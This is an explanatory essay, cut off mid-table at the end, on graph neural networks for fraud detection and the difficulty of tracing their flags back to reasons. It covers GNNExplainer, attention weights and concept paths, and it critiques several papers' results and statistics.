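A graph neural network learns a rule for combining an account's data with its neighbours' data, and the rule also works for new accounts. Yang and Eranki (2026), in *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction*, give the rule for GraphSAGE, a widely used network of this kind. For a single type of link, it is

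hᵥ′ = σ( W · [ hᵥ ‖ mean(hᵤ) ] )

hᵥ is account v's current list of numbers, and mean(hᵤ) is the average of its neighbours' lists. ‖ joins the two lists end to end, W is a table of weights adjusted in training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. In one round of message passing, the network applies the rule to every account at once. It usually then runs another round with a new W.

A simplified version shows why the number of rounds matters. Each account starts with the number 1, and in each round it adds its payers' current numbers to its own. In the comparison pair K′ and L′, K′ has only one payer.

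| Account | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, paid by eight accounts | 1 | 9 | 17 |
| L, paid by K | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| K′, paid by one account | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| L′, paid by K′ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

After one round, K and K′ have different numbers, but L and L′ still have the same one. The effect of K's eight payers reaches L only in the second round, and it would take a third to reach an account that L pays.

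The table adds the payers' numbers, whereas GraphSAGE's rule averages them. The average of eight 1s is 1, the same as for a single payer, so with these starting numbers averaging would give K and K′ the same result. The usual remedy is to include each account's number of links in its starting data, so the graph network then relies on a counted feature too.

The final numbers are hard to explain. The 11 for L doesn't show which accounts it came from, and a real embedding has perhaps 256 such numbers. If a method divided a score among them, an investigator would learn only that position 14, for example, contributed 0.3. Separate methods are therefore used to trace a flag back through the graph.

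### Payroll fraud in synthetic companies

*Payroll Fraud Detection in Synthetic HR/ERP Graphs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives auditors the most direct comparison of these approaches, using only synthetic data. Each of the 24 test companies has 150 to 240 existing employees, 72 new hires and 32 new vendors. The task is to find new hires and vendors with a hidden, fraudulent tie to an existing employee. In the simplest cases two links connect them, as when a new hire's pay goes to the employee's own bank account. With three links, the account might belong to the employee's emergency contact, and with four, to someone who lives at the employee's address. The methods scored all 483,912 possible pairs of a new hire or vendor with an existing employee, of which 576 were frauds. No test company appeared in the training data, which rules out embeddings tied to particular accounts.

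For each fraud, the generator also built a harmless twin with exactly the same chain of links but mostly better paperwork, such as an authorisation to pay a family member and a conflict-of-interest declaration filed on time. The researchers added the twins after finding a flaw in their first version. Graph networks had scored as high as 0.997 out of 1, but a check that used only the shape of the graph and ignored every record also separated the planted frauds from the harmless look-alikes almost perfectly (0.990, where 0.5 is chance). The code that planted the frauds had left traces, such as an extra emergency contact for the guilty employee, and the networks had apparently learned those. With the twins, the same check scored between 0.493 and 0.514, which is about chance. Other results on synthetic fraud data may contain similar shortcuts that nobody has looked for.

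The table shows average precision, which is high when a method ranks the frauds near the top of its list. A perfect list scores 1, and a random one about 0.001. The last column shows the chance that a method ranks a fraud above a harmless twin.

| Method | All frauds | Two links | Three links | Four links | Fraud above twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules, including checks of paperwork | 0.347 | 0.650 | 0.081 | 0.000 | 0.796 |
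| Query that follows chains and ignores paperwork | 0.311 | 0.282 | 0.220 | 0.104 | 0.500 |
| Boosted trees with counted chains and paperwork | 0.823 | 0.603 | 0.692 | 0.646 | 0.853 |
| Graph neural network (GraIL-style) | 0.663 | 0.442 | 0.501 | 0.272 | 0.674 |

Relations clearly help here. The rules match identifiers directly, so they do well when two records share a bank account but fail completely when the chain between them has four links. The graph network reaches the longer chains, but boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, do much better on these. Their inputs are counts of each type of chain, which a reviewer can read.

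The chain query shows the limit of relational evidence by itself. It finds some four-link frauds, but it ranks frauds above their twins exactly half the time, which is no better than chance. An auditor can use a chain to decide whom to check, but needs the paperwork to determine whether the chain is innocent, just as a hotel invoice would settle the school-trip case.

The comparison somewhat favours the trees. The researchers tuned them for this data but left the graph networks at settings from an earlier phase. They also counted chains of up to four links, the longest that the generator plants. A real fraud could use a kind of chain that they did not count.

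A further test used larger companies in which 2% of the new hires and vendors were fraudulent. Each company reviewed the 14 names, or 2%, that each method ranked as most suspicious. About 10 of the 14 were frauds for both the boosted trees and a graph network that scored each name directly, compared with between 8 and 9 for the detailed rules and 3 for a list of ten standard red flags. Fraud rates in payment data are far lower than 2%, so a bank should expect a much smaller share of the cases it reviews to be frauds.

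Company records are also messier than these. The researchers simulated this by breaking 40% of the links to bank accounts, addresses and phones, as happens when staff enter the same account twice in different formats. A chain fails if any one of its links breaks, and the trees' score on four-link frauds fell from 0.646 to 0.116. For scoring whole names, the trees fell from 0.861 to 0.683, below the graph network, which fell only from 0.752 to 0.712. Counting chains therefore works best for a company with clean master data.

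### Relations against strong single-record models

Credit scoring is a harder test of whether relations help, because lenders have worked on single-record models for decades. Yang and Eranki used a public data set from the lender Home Credit with 307,511 loan applications, about 8% of which ended in default. They built a graph of 31 million points, covering applicants, past loans, credit-bureau records, instalments and monthly balances.

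The researchers scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter. Boosted trees on hand-built features scored 0.769. The best graph network scored 0.751, while GraphSAGE scored 0.740, about the same as logistic regression, a simple linear model, at 0.739. Only a combination beat the trees alone. Adding the best network's embeddings to the trees' inputs raised the score to 0.782 and raised a measure close to average precision from 0.254 to 0.281.

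This is a useful gain, but it is little evidence about the value of relations between people. The links follow the keys in the lender's database, and each past loan, instalment or bureau record belongs to one applicant, so no path leads from one borrower to another. The embeddings probably summarise each person's own history better than the hand-built averages do. In the eight-payer example, the equivalent would be linking K to its own payments but not to the payers.

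The links do connect different accounts in *PREF-Gate* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which studies two public graphs of online reviews (Amazon and Yelp) and one of financial transactions (TFinance). It separates what a detector can take from a neighbour's features, such as age or activity, from what it can take from the neighbour's label, fraudulent or honest.

Using neighbours' features improves detection on some graphs. Liu and colleagues trained the same small neural network with and without the neighbours' average features. Average precision rose from 0.525 to 0.614 on Yelp and from 0.721 to 0.810 on TFinance, but fell from 0.885 to 0.876 on Amazon. They then gave boosted trees the neighbours' averages and each account's difference from those averages. The trees scored higher than every graph neural network that ran successfully on all three data sets, with 0.886 on TFinance against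 0.867 for the best network.

Labels need more care. If the only labelled payer of K is a known fraudster, the raw fraud rate among K's labelled neighbours is 100%, but it rests on one case. The program therefore pulls the rate towards the overall fraud rate:

μ = (k + κπ) / (m + κ)

Here m is the number of labelled neighbours, k is how many of them are fraudulent, π is the overall fraud rate, and κ sets how much weight the overall rate gets. With κ = 12 and TFinance's fraud rate of 4.6%, one labelled neighbour that is fraudulent gives 12%, and eight that are all fraudulent give 43%. The program also leaves out every label from the data reserved for testing and the account's own label, which would reveal the answer during training.

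Liu and colleagues used held-out validation data to choose among a model without labels, a model with them, and three mixtures of the two. On the two review graphs, the model without labels did best on validation in all ten runs. On TFinance, a mixture did best in all five, and using it raised average precision from 0.886 to 0.891. The model with labels did worse than the model without them on all three graphs, scoring 0.593 against 0.810 on Yelp.

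The study doesn't quite isolate the effect of the labels, because the two models are different kinds of tree ensemble. Some of the loss on Yelp may come from the weaker ensemble, and some of the small gain on TFinance may come from combining two different models, which often helps a little whatever their inputs are. It is still sensible for a bank to test neighbours' labels on its own held-out cases, since it loses little if they turn out to be useless.

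### When fraudsters change their ties

Validation on past cases assumes that future fraudsters will behave like past ones. But fraudsters can change whom they deal with, by adding ties to ordinary accounts or dropping ties to accomplices. *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* (Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim, 2026) examines how these changes affect detectors.

The researchers trained detectors on unaltered data, then gave each simulated fraudster a limited budget for changing ties and looked for the changes that lowered the fraud score most. They did this on four graphs of real data, one of simulated card payments, and one that is fully artificial. For every detector that used the graph, they ran a similar one that ignored it. After the changes, the detector that used the graph did worse than its counterpart in 58 of 90 settings.

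On the Yelp graph, using relations raised a neural network's chance of ranking a fraud above an honest case from 0.836 to 0.915. When the most useful relation was easy to manipulate, the chance fell to 0.043, so the network almost always ranked the fraud as safer. When that relation was hard to manipulate, the chance fell to 0.639, well below the 0.836 without relations. A version based on boosted trees held up better in the second scenario, at 0.924 compared with 0.935 without relations.

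These are close to worst cases because the simulated fraudsters know the detector and can search for the most effective change. The researchers assumed the costs of manipulation rather than measuring them, and they did not observe real fraudsters adapting. Even so, a test on clean data can overstate the value of relations, and the test alone can't show by how much.

Detectors that learn from relations are weakest on accounts with few ties. A network that averages over neighbours has nothing to average for an isolated account, so a single new tie determines the whole result. For an account with 30 ties, one more has a weight of only 1 in 31. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim therefore tried using a relation only for accounts with enough ties. This helped on 2 of the 17 relations they tested, and in both, some of the fraudsters had no ties.

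Their more general method tests candidate detectors against simulated manipulation and keeps the one that performs best. In 82% of 225 selections, the detector it kept did not use the graph.

The real graph closest to audit work covers financial-statement fraud among listed companies, which are linked by investments, suppliers and customers. Relations didn't help there, even on unaltered data. Boosted trees scored 0.785 with them and 0.789 without, and for any given type of link, 70% to 91% of the fraudulent companies had no neighbours.

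### Embeddings from billions of payments

Payment companies now train embeddings on far more data than any of these studies used. In 2025 Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, announced a Payments Foundation Model trained on tens of billions of transactions. A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Stripe reported that the model raised its detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%. In these attacks, criminals make many small payments to find out which stolen cards still work. The announcement gives neither the starting rate nor the number of false alerts. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview with the company's head of data and AI, the model turns transactions into embeddings. Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* adds that the company's fraud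 system also learns an embedding for each business, to capture what normal payments look like there.

In *TREASURE*, Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) at Visa trained a model to predict the next transaction on each card, including the merchant, amount and time. Visa has more than 150 million merchants, too many to score for every prediction, so training compares the true merchant with a random sample of others. They report that the model improved the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over Visa's production systems. Another Visa model, *TransactionGPT* (2025), also beat a production model at finding anomalous transactions. The bank Revolut has built a similar model, *PRAGMA* (2026). According to *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on cash-flow forecasting, PRAGMA was trained on 24 billion events from 26 million users.

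TREASURE and PRAGMA learn from one card's or one customer's history at a time. Such a model might well flag K, whose history contains eight incoming payments and a large outgoing one, but L's history shows only 7,000 received from K. *PRAGMA* leaves relational tasks such as anti-money-laundering to future work.

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Ant International, a payment company based in Singapore. The model combines histories of the user, card and device with the fields of the payment and an embedding of the user's links to other users. A card payment must get an answer within 250 milliseconds, and message passing takes too long for that, so the system computes the graph embeddings in advance and looks them up.

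The company tested the model on live card payments from June to October 2026, against two models it already used. For the first eight weeks, all three scored payments but blocked none. The 0.5% of payments that the new model rated riskiest contained 29.8% of the fraud, compared with 7.4% and 16.5% for the older models. Each model then made real decisions for its share of the traffic, and the new model's chargebacks (payments that banks reversed after a dispute) were 26% to 28% lower than those of the weaker of the two older models. The headline 37.9% fall in losses covers the whole test, including the weeks when no model blocked payments, so the 26% to 28% figure is safer to rely on.

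Han and colleagues also removed each part of the model in turn on a sample of past payments. Without the graph, the share of fraud caught in the riskiest 0.5% fell from 10.1% to 5.5%. The graph alone caught only 0.7%, so it helps mainly when combined with the other parts, as in the credit study. The gain is uncertain because the 10.1% has a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points.

None of this explains why the system stopped a particular payment. Han and colleagues partly address this by interpreting groups of embeddings. They plotted 2,880 payment histories that people had already annotated, then examined one dense region of the plot. Most histories there showed attempts to evade the controls, typically quick retries at the same merchant after a refusal. The median gap between attempts was 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours elsewhere. An investigator could use this description, but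 it applies to the group and may not explain any one score.

Stripe does show businesses risk factors for individual payments, such as how often payments linked to the customer's email address succeed across its network (*Risk insights*, Stripe's documentation). The page doesn't mention embeddings or explain how these factors relate to the risk score. According to Bakouch's *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, Stripe also offers companies that run marketplaces AI-written insights into why it flagged an account.

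The same panel shows related payments, meaning others to the same business that share a customer ID, IP address or card number. This can expose a card-testing attack when many different cards appear behind one IP address. But the panel would show the same related payments whether or not they had affected the score.

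## How is a flag traced back from an embedding to a relational pattern?

Suppose a graph neural network gives account L a fraud score of 0.90. L received 7,000 from K the day after eight people each paid K 900. If SHAP divides the score among the numbers in L's embedding, the investigator learns only that, for example, dimension 17 contributed 0.31.

Dimension 17 of an embedding has no fixed meaning. Training starts from random weights, so a second network trained on the same payments would arrange its numbers differently. An engineer could also swap dimensions 17 and 42 throughout the trained network without changing any score. The investigator needs a list of payments to check, and preferably a name for the pattern they form.

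### Counts with names

The simplest solution is to give the detector columns that people can read, such as "distinct payers in two days", and attribute the score to those. A count can also be traced to its evidence, because the program computed it from particular payments and can list them again. If "distinct payers of L's payer: 8" receives the largest share of L's score, a single query can retrieve the eight payments of 900.

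Using counts of relational patterns as model inputs does not have to reduce accuracy. In the payroll-fraud experiment, boosted trees with counted chains beat the graph network. But this approach misses patterns that nobody thought to count, and a Shapley calculation still splits the effect of a combination across separate columns. Each column looks harmless by itself, because having many payers is normal for a shop and passing on 97% of one's income is normal for someone with a high rent.

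*FraudGNAM* (Lee and Kim, 2026) builds the fraud score from separate terms for single features and pairs of features. The combination of many payers and nearly all money paid out could then have its own share of the score. The model also uses filters that work at several scales of the graph, and I suspect a share for one of those would help an investigator about as little as a single embedding dimension.

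### Searching for the links that keep the score

GNNExplainer, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from a finished graph network and one of its predictions. It looks for a small part of the graph, G_S, and a small set of features, X_S, that carry as much information as possible about the prediction Y:

max MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S, X = X_S)

MI is mutual information and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is fixed once the network is trained, so the search only has to minimize the last term, which is small when the network's prediction has little uncertainty given only the chosen links and features.

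L's neighbourhood has nine links, which make 512 possible subsets, and a busy account may have thousands of links within two steps. Instead of trying the subsets, GNNExplainer gives each link a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that scales whatever the network passes along that link. It then adjusts all the masks together, much as training adjusts a network's weights. In simplified form, it minimises

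−ln p + λ · Σ mₑ

Here p is the probability that the masked network gives to the original prediction, mₑ is the mask on link e, and λ is the penalty for each link kept. Another term pushes every mask towards 0 or 1, and a second set of masks covers the features.

The price has a large effect on the answer. Suppose the explainer always keeps the payment from K to L, and the score falls as follows when it drops some of K's payers:

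| Payers kept | Score for L | Cost at λ = 0.01 | Cost at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.195 | 0.555 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 0.197 | 0.517 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.198 | 0.478 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.211 | 0.451 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.407 | 0.607 |

With the lower penalty on explanation size, the best explanation contains all eight payers. With the higher penalty it contains five, and since the payers are interchangeable, 56 different sets of five are equally good. The starting values of the masks determine which set appears. If the screen highlights only payers 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, an investigator might think the other three are irrelevant and clear them, even though they belong to the same ring.

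The explainer returns weighted links and features but no name for the pattern. Here an investigator would probably recognise a possible money mule, though a parent collecting money for a school trip would produce the same pattern.

Later methods change parts of this procedure. PGExplainer (2020) trains one additional network to predict the masks, so a new flag doesn't need a separate search. SubgraphX (2021) uses Shapley values to score connected groups of links, so links can receive credit jointly. According to *Explaining GNN Predictions for Compliance*, a guide from Kumo, which sells graph models, GNNExplainer takes seconds per account. At five seconds each, the 10,089 alerts in the earlier example would take about 14 hours, which is acceptable for an overnight run.

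*SEFraud* (2024) describes a detector, used by the Chinese bank ICBC, that learns its masks during training and so produces an explanation with each score. In the published example, the system labels a user a fraudster because of a flow of funds to or from another user and because of the user's capital balance, subprime loans and education background. An investigator can follow up the flow of funds. The use of education background would worry me if I worked in the bank's compliance department, because a customer could reasonably ask why their schooling counted towards an accusation of fraud. Revealing this makes the model look worse, but it is a good reason to have the explanation.

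*Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) discusses a comparable system, eBay's xFraud, as a forerunner. xFraud's developers compared the explainer's output with human annotations. Agreement with annotators is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but it can be misleading about whether the explanation is faithful to the model. In the first version of the payroll data, a faithful explainer might have highlighted the extra emergency contact that revealed the planted frauds, and annotators looking for fraud would have marked the explanation wrong.

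*Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* also argues that companies need automatic explanations to eliminate human intervention in fraud detection. This is a strange reason, since an explanation is only useful if somebody reads it before acting on the flag.

### Attention weights

Some graph networks learn how much weight to give each neighbour. In a graph attention network, an account's new list of numbers is

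hᵥ′ = σ( Σ αᵥᵤ · W hᵤ )

where the attention weights αᵥᵤ over v's neighbours add up to 1. These weights cost nothing extra, since the network computes them for every score, and it is tempting to read them as reasons. If payer 3 has a weight of 0.60 and the other seven share the rest, payer 3 seems to be the one who matters.

A payer's weight alone doesn't determine its effect on the score, because the weight multiplies W hᵤ. A weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.1 adds 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of 5 adds 0.5. If all eight payers have identical data, their weighted average is the same whatever the weights are, so payer 3's weight of 0.60 has no effect on the score.

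Another problem arises at L, which has only one payer, K. In a network that attends only to payers, the weight on K is always 1, even if K had sent 7 instead of 7,000. The weights from a single round also don't show that payer 3 affects L through K, because that takes two rounds. Most attention networks have several sets of weights in each round, so one set is incomplete even for a single round.

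An attention weight may prove little, as a fraud system by Uddin unintentionally shows. The system uses a language model to draft reports of suspicious activity, but allows a statement about timing only if an attention weight exceeds 0.063. Every test case passed. According to the system's documentation, this was almost guaranteed because the weights cover only four time steps. Four weights that add up to 1 always include one of at least 0.25.

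*Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (Uddin, 2026) re-examines the claim that one feature of the links between banks drove the same system's results. The feature measures how far fraud reports at two banks tend to coincide. The system had originally scored 0.515 in average precision, compared with 0.356 for the best rival graph network. Removing the feature cut the score to 0.249. Shuffling it among the pairs of banks gave 0.248, which seemed to prove that the network relied on real relations.

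The audit found that the gain had coincided with a defect in the message passing. After Uddin corrected the defect, the feature showed no detectable advantage in a paired comparison over 20 random starts. On AMLWorld, IBM's synthetic money-laundering data, the feature was not significantly better than a simple exposure score with no trained parameters.

The original experiment's score of 0.249 was a warning sign. The experiment labelled synthetic banks as risky according to three figures, all of which were among the network's inputs, so the network should have scored far higher. In a further experiment with real enforcement actions as labels, the system scored 0.299 with the feature and 0.296 without it. Both scores were slightly below the roughly 0.305 expected from a random ranking, since 30.5% of those banks had an enforcement action.

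Explanations inherit the faults of the detector. An explainer applied to the defective version might have highlighted particular links between banks, and might even have been faithful to the model, but a supervisor would still have learned nothing about fraud. Before a bank shows investigators which relations raised a score, it should check that relations improve the detector, over many random starts and against a simple baseline.

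### Scoring the relation itself

Scoring relations directly can avoid some of the work of tracing a flag back from an embedding. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) do this for ledgers in *Unsupervised Graph Modeling for Anomaly Detection in Accounting Subject Relationships*. Each account is a node, and two accounts are linked if they appear in the same business record. After cleaning, their data from the state of Oklahoma's public general ledger contained 4.9 million records, 1,796 accounts and 286,903 distinct links, so nearly a fifth of all possible pairs of accounts appear together in at least one record.

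A graph neural network computes an embedding z for every account. The model then estimates the probability that accounts u and v belong together, and scores the link by how improbable it is:

pᵤᵥ = sigmoid(zᵤ · zᵥ)  and  Sᵤᵥ = 1 − pᵤᵥ

zᵤ · zᵥ multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results, and the sigmoid function squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. If the sum for "rent" and "bank" is 3, the probability is 95% and the score is 0.05. If the sum for "travel expenses" and "long-term loans" is −2, the probability is 12% and the score is 0.88. The auditor never sees an embedding. The flag names two accounts, and the auditor can pull every entry that links them. An account's own score is the average or weighted sum of its links' scores.

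The formula gives a pair of accounts the same score whichever one is debited, because zᵤ · zᵥ equals zᵥ · zᵤ. A debit to bank and a credit to revenue is an ordinary sale, while the reverse may be a refund or someone taking money out. Wang and colleagues build the graph with directed links, but this final step cannot use the direction to distinguish the two bookings. Each pair also gets only one score for the whole period, so a fraudulent entry between two accounts that often appear together gets the same low score as their other entries.

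The reported accuracy is hard to interpret. The model had a 0.93 chance of ranking an anomaly above a normal case, compared with 0.88 for the best of seven rivals. But it is unclear from the paper who decided which relations in Oklahoma's ledger were anomalous, and the figures are inconsistent. If 79 of the top 100 items were anomalies, and these were 75% of all anomalies, there were about 105 in total. The stated precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.85 then imply that the model flagged about 102 items, of which about 90 were anomalies. The top 100 would therefore contain at least 87 anomalies, not 79. Averaging over several test periods might explain the gap. I would treat the method as sensible but its accuracy as unproven. No auditor has tried its flags.

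*Beyond Single Transactions* (2026) applies a similar idea to money laundering. It treats each pair of consecutive payments, such as "payer 3 pays K, K pays L" in the example, as a single item with its own data. The system scores these pairs and maps the predictions back to the original payments. The paper is about detection, not explanation, but an investigator can learn more from a score for a two-payment chain than from a score for L alone.

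### Rules and experts inside the network

Another approach feeds named patterns into the network in the hope of giving its scores reasons people can read. *RAD* (Dahle, Tumlin and colleagues, 2026) does this with rules. It first trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on labelled records. Every path from the top of a tree to an end point is a candidate rule, such as "more than five payers in two days and over 90% paid out". The program keeps rules that cover enough cases and pick out anomalies well. If 1.5% of all accounts are anomalous and a rule covers 40 accounts, of which 12 are anomalous, its confidence is 30% and its lift is 20, because anomalies are 20 times as common among those accounts as overall. A language model may then tighten or combine the rules, and the program rechecks each new version against the data.

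Each surviving rule becomes a yes/no column. K would get a 1 in the column for the rule above, added to its ordinary data before message passing begins. In a payment graph, that 1 also affects L, because it is part of what K passes on.

RAD's best result comes from login records with planted attacks at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Its average precision was above 0.6, while graph networks without rules reached at most 0.015. The rules probably explain only part of that gap, because an autoencoder with neither graph nor rules scored 0.525 once the researchers trained it, like RAD, to rank labelled attacks above ordinary logins. On data about customers who stop writing Amazon reviews, RAD scored 0.043 and the graph networks scored 0.037. None of the tests used financial records.

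The rules that K meets may not explain its flag, because after two rounds of message passing the rule column is one input among many and the score may not depend on it. Changing the column from 1 to 0 and scoring K again would quickly show whether it does. Dahle and colleagues leave the use of the rules as explanations to future work. The method also needs labelled anomalies to find its rules, which is a problem for auditors.

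In *Explainable Heterogeneous Anomaly Detection in Financial Networks via Adaptive Expert Routing*, Li and Fan (2025) build causes into their system instead of rules. The system monitors 100 US stocks with four small networks, called experts, one each for price shocks, loss of liquidity, contagion between firms and trend reversals. A router assigns the experts weights that add up to 1. Each expert reconstructs its own group of market indicators, and the weighted sum of their errors is part of the anomaly score. Li and Fan offer the weights as "interpretable proxies" for the cause.

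When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the weight on price shocks rose by 88% among bank stocks and by 2% among other stocks. When investors unwound bets financed in yen in August 2024, it rose by 31% among bank stocks and by 39% among other stocks. The weights thus separated a shock to one sector from a shock to the whole market without any labels, but this success comes from only two cases, both of which were already well understood.

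The weights are less reliable as an explanation of what caused a flag. An expert's contribution to the score is its weight times its error. If the price expert has a weight of 0.6 and an error of 0.1, it contributes 0.06, while the liquidity expert with a weight of 0.4 and an error of 0.9 contributes 0.36. Someone looking only at the weights would attribute the flag to prices, although liquidity contributed six times as much to the score. Training makes this worse because it minimises the weighted error, which pushes the router to favour the expert that reconstructs a stock's indicators best, and that expert's low error marks the stock as least unusual.

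The designers also biased the router toward some experts, so that with no other evidence it would put about 32% of the weight on liquidity and 19% on price shocks. They penalised average weights outside 15% to 35%. Li and Fan did not check the weights against independently established causes. Showing each expert's weight multiplied by its error would be a better explanation, and the system already computes both.

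### Regions of the learned space

Auditors can also look at where an entry lies among all the others. In *Detection of Accounting Anomalies in the Latent Space*, Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2019) used an adversarial autoencoder to compress each journal entry to two numbers, which place it as a point on a flat map. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these points from points drawn at random around a few fixed centres. The autoencoder learns to make its points hard to distinguish from the random ones, which pulls the entries into groups around the centres. The researchers chose the number of centres in advance and tried 5, 10 and 15.

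The groups made accounting sense when their entries were read. In a real company's ledger, groups corresponded to automated payment runs, outgoing customer invoices and movements of materials. An auditor can therefore put a flagged entry in context, such as "this lies among the customer invoices but has an account that invoices don't use". The auditor can also use the map to choose a sample by taking some entries from every group.

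The anomaly score combines two measurements, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

AS = α · RE + (1 − α) · MD

RE is the reconstruction error, MD is the distance to the nearest centre, and the main experiments used α = 0.8. Schreyer and colleagues expected global anomalies to lie far from every centre, and local anomalies, the unusual combinations, to lie inside a group but be reconstructed poorly. An auditor could then use the two parts of the score to decide which kind of anomaly to look for.

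Their results only partly support this. With 15 centres, the planted global anomalies in the real ledger had an average score of 0.532. Distance can contribute at most 0.2 at this setting, so at least 0.33 came from reconstruction error. Global anomalies evidently raise both measurements, so a high reconstruction error can't identify an anomaly as local.

The scores of regular and anomalous entries also overlap. With five centres, regular entries averaged 0.045, planted global anomalies 0.295 (standard deviation 0.233) and planted local anomalies 0.248 (standard deviation 0.276), so many planted anomalies must have scored no higher than regular entries. Some entries that were not planted also scored high, including impairment postings, unusually large purchase orders, and entries by users who had changed departments. Auditors' initial feedback on these was favourable, but the paper reports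 no systematic test with auditors.

An entry's position on the map does not explain why it was flagged. The researchers named the groups by reading their entries, and another reader might choose other names. To find out which field made an entry odd, the auditor would have to go back to the errors for the individual fields, which RESHAPE and similar methods explain.

### A path through concepts

In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, Na, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that SHAP misses the route laundered money takes because it breaks a flag into separate features. Their system, RDLI, is meant to supply "path-level explanations" instead, and 24 professionals rated these above a list of features.

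A path in RDLI is a four-level classification that contains no accounts, so in the eight-payer case it would not run from payer 3 to K to L. The researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each transaction in a small sample along with expert descriptions of crime patterns, and assign it an anomaly type, a subtype family, a subtype and some keywords. A path is one line through this hierarchy, perhaps "laundering, layering, rapid forwarding, 'many senders'".

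The system uses DeepWalk to learn an embedding for each concept and adds up the embeddings along a transaction's path. It joins the result to the transaction's ordinary data and to related news, and passes everything to a detector. The researchers tried boosted trees, a recurrent network that reads transactions in sequence, and a graph neural network. To explain a flag, RDLI then picks the path with the highest value of

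λ₁ · sim(xᵢ, P) + λ₂ · sim(Eᵢ, P)

where xᵢ is the transaction, Eᵢ is the retrieved news, P is a candidate path and sim is a measure of similarity.

The formula includes neither the detector nor its score, so it would give the same path if the bank replaced the boosted trees with the recurrent network, or even with random flagging. It would also give a path for a transaction that no detector had flagged. The explanation therefore shows which known crime pattern the transaction resembles, which may be useful to an investigator, but it doesn't show why the model flagged the transaction.

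The concepts are indirectly connected to the flag because they are also inputs to the detector. Adding their embeddings raised the boosted trees' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.78 to 0.98, and adding the news raised it to nearly 1, so the concepts probably do affect many scores. But so large a jump is also suspicious, because in the published procedure the language model annotates every transaction, including those in the test set. The procedure excludes the anomaly type as a direct input, but the detector still receives embeddings of a concept path that begins with it. If the language model applies the label "layering" only to transactions it classifies as criminal, the detector may largely be repeating that classification. The accurate explanation for a flag would then be that a language model classified the transaction as resembling layering.

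The gains did not carry over reliably to card payments, where the recurrent network's F1 score fell from 0.50 to 0.08 with RDLI. The paper nevertheless describes consistent improvement. It also reports perfect recall for all three detectors, although its results show 0.92 for the boosted trees.

The user study had 24 participants with experience in crypto transactions, anomaly detection or compliance. Each participant reviewed two flagged cases. For each case, they saw a summary of the transaction's observable attributes and an RDLI explanation in prose with expert knowledge and context. They rated both explanations on five-point scales for trust, usefulness, clarity and similar qualities. RDLI was rated better on every measure reported.

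The evidence on trust is weaker than the paper states. Ignoring the sign, the t-values for trust in the two cases are 2.35 and 2.30, which with 24 paired ratings give p-values of about 0.03, not the printed "< .004" and "< .001". The study made twelve such comparisons, so a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.004. Ratings of how well the explanation explained the case show a much larger difference, with t-values of 6.9 and 6.0, and this result is solid.

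It is less clear what the participants were responding to. One explanation was a list of attributes and the other was connected prose that named a crime, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the format, the expert knowledge and the path. The list was not a SHAP explanation, though the paper presents the study as a test of the argument against SHAP. The participants did not have to decide whether a flag was correct, and no case contained a wrong explanation. A simple control would give the same panel equally fluent prose built around a randomly chosen path. If the ratings stayed high, that would suggest the participants were responding to the prose rather than the path.

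## When does an attribution give the wrong reason?

The reason given for a flag can be wrong about the model or about the transaction. If the score came from the tax code, an explanation that cites the posting time is wrong about the model. One that cites the tax code is right about the model, but it is wrong about the transaction if the tax code has nothing to do with the problem in the entry. Even a perfect explanation method can produce the second error, because a faithful explanation reflects whatever the model has learned. For example, an explanation that revealed the payroll networks' reliance on the extra emergency contact would have helped their developers but not someone looking for fraud in a real company.

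A reason can be wrong about the model or wrong about the transaction, and the two errors need different checks. An analyst can test a reason against the model by changing the named field, scoring the record again and seeing whether the score falls. Testing it against the transaction requires somebody to look at the invoice or already know whether the reason is right.

Researchers sometimes mistake a feature's usefulness to a detector for evidence of a causal link to fraud. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026), a study of financial fraud detection, removed the group of features that SHAP ranked highest. The detector's chance of ranking a fraud above a legitimate payment fell by 0.029, and the paper concludes that these features are "causally consistent with fraud". The fall shows only that the features help the detector. Removing the extra emergency contact would also have lowered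 the payroll networks' scores.

Some methods explain a flagged record without using the model, so they may find a real oddity that played no part in the score. Jadhav and colleagues assumed the detector was unknown when they designed their three methods for financial statements, so those methods look for whatever makes a company unusual among its peers. Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, review a similar method called COIN. It groups normal records close to the flagged one and looks for the features that best separate the flagged record from each group. Such a method also needs a good measure of distance between records, and the reviewers point out that creating one amounts to building a second detector.

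### Two features that always agree

Suppose a ledger tool scores every manual entry 1 and every automatic entry 0, and uses no other feature. One clerk, Weber, posts all the manual entries and no others, and these make up 10% of the ledger. The features "manual" and "posted by Weber" therefore always match. For a manual entry, the SHAP values must add up to 0.90, which is the score of 1 minus the average score of 0.10.

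The answer depends on how the program fills in a feature that it treats as absent:

| | Copied from any entry | Copied only from entries that match the known feature |
|---|---|---|
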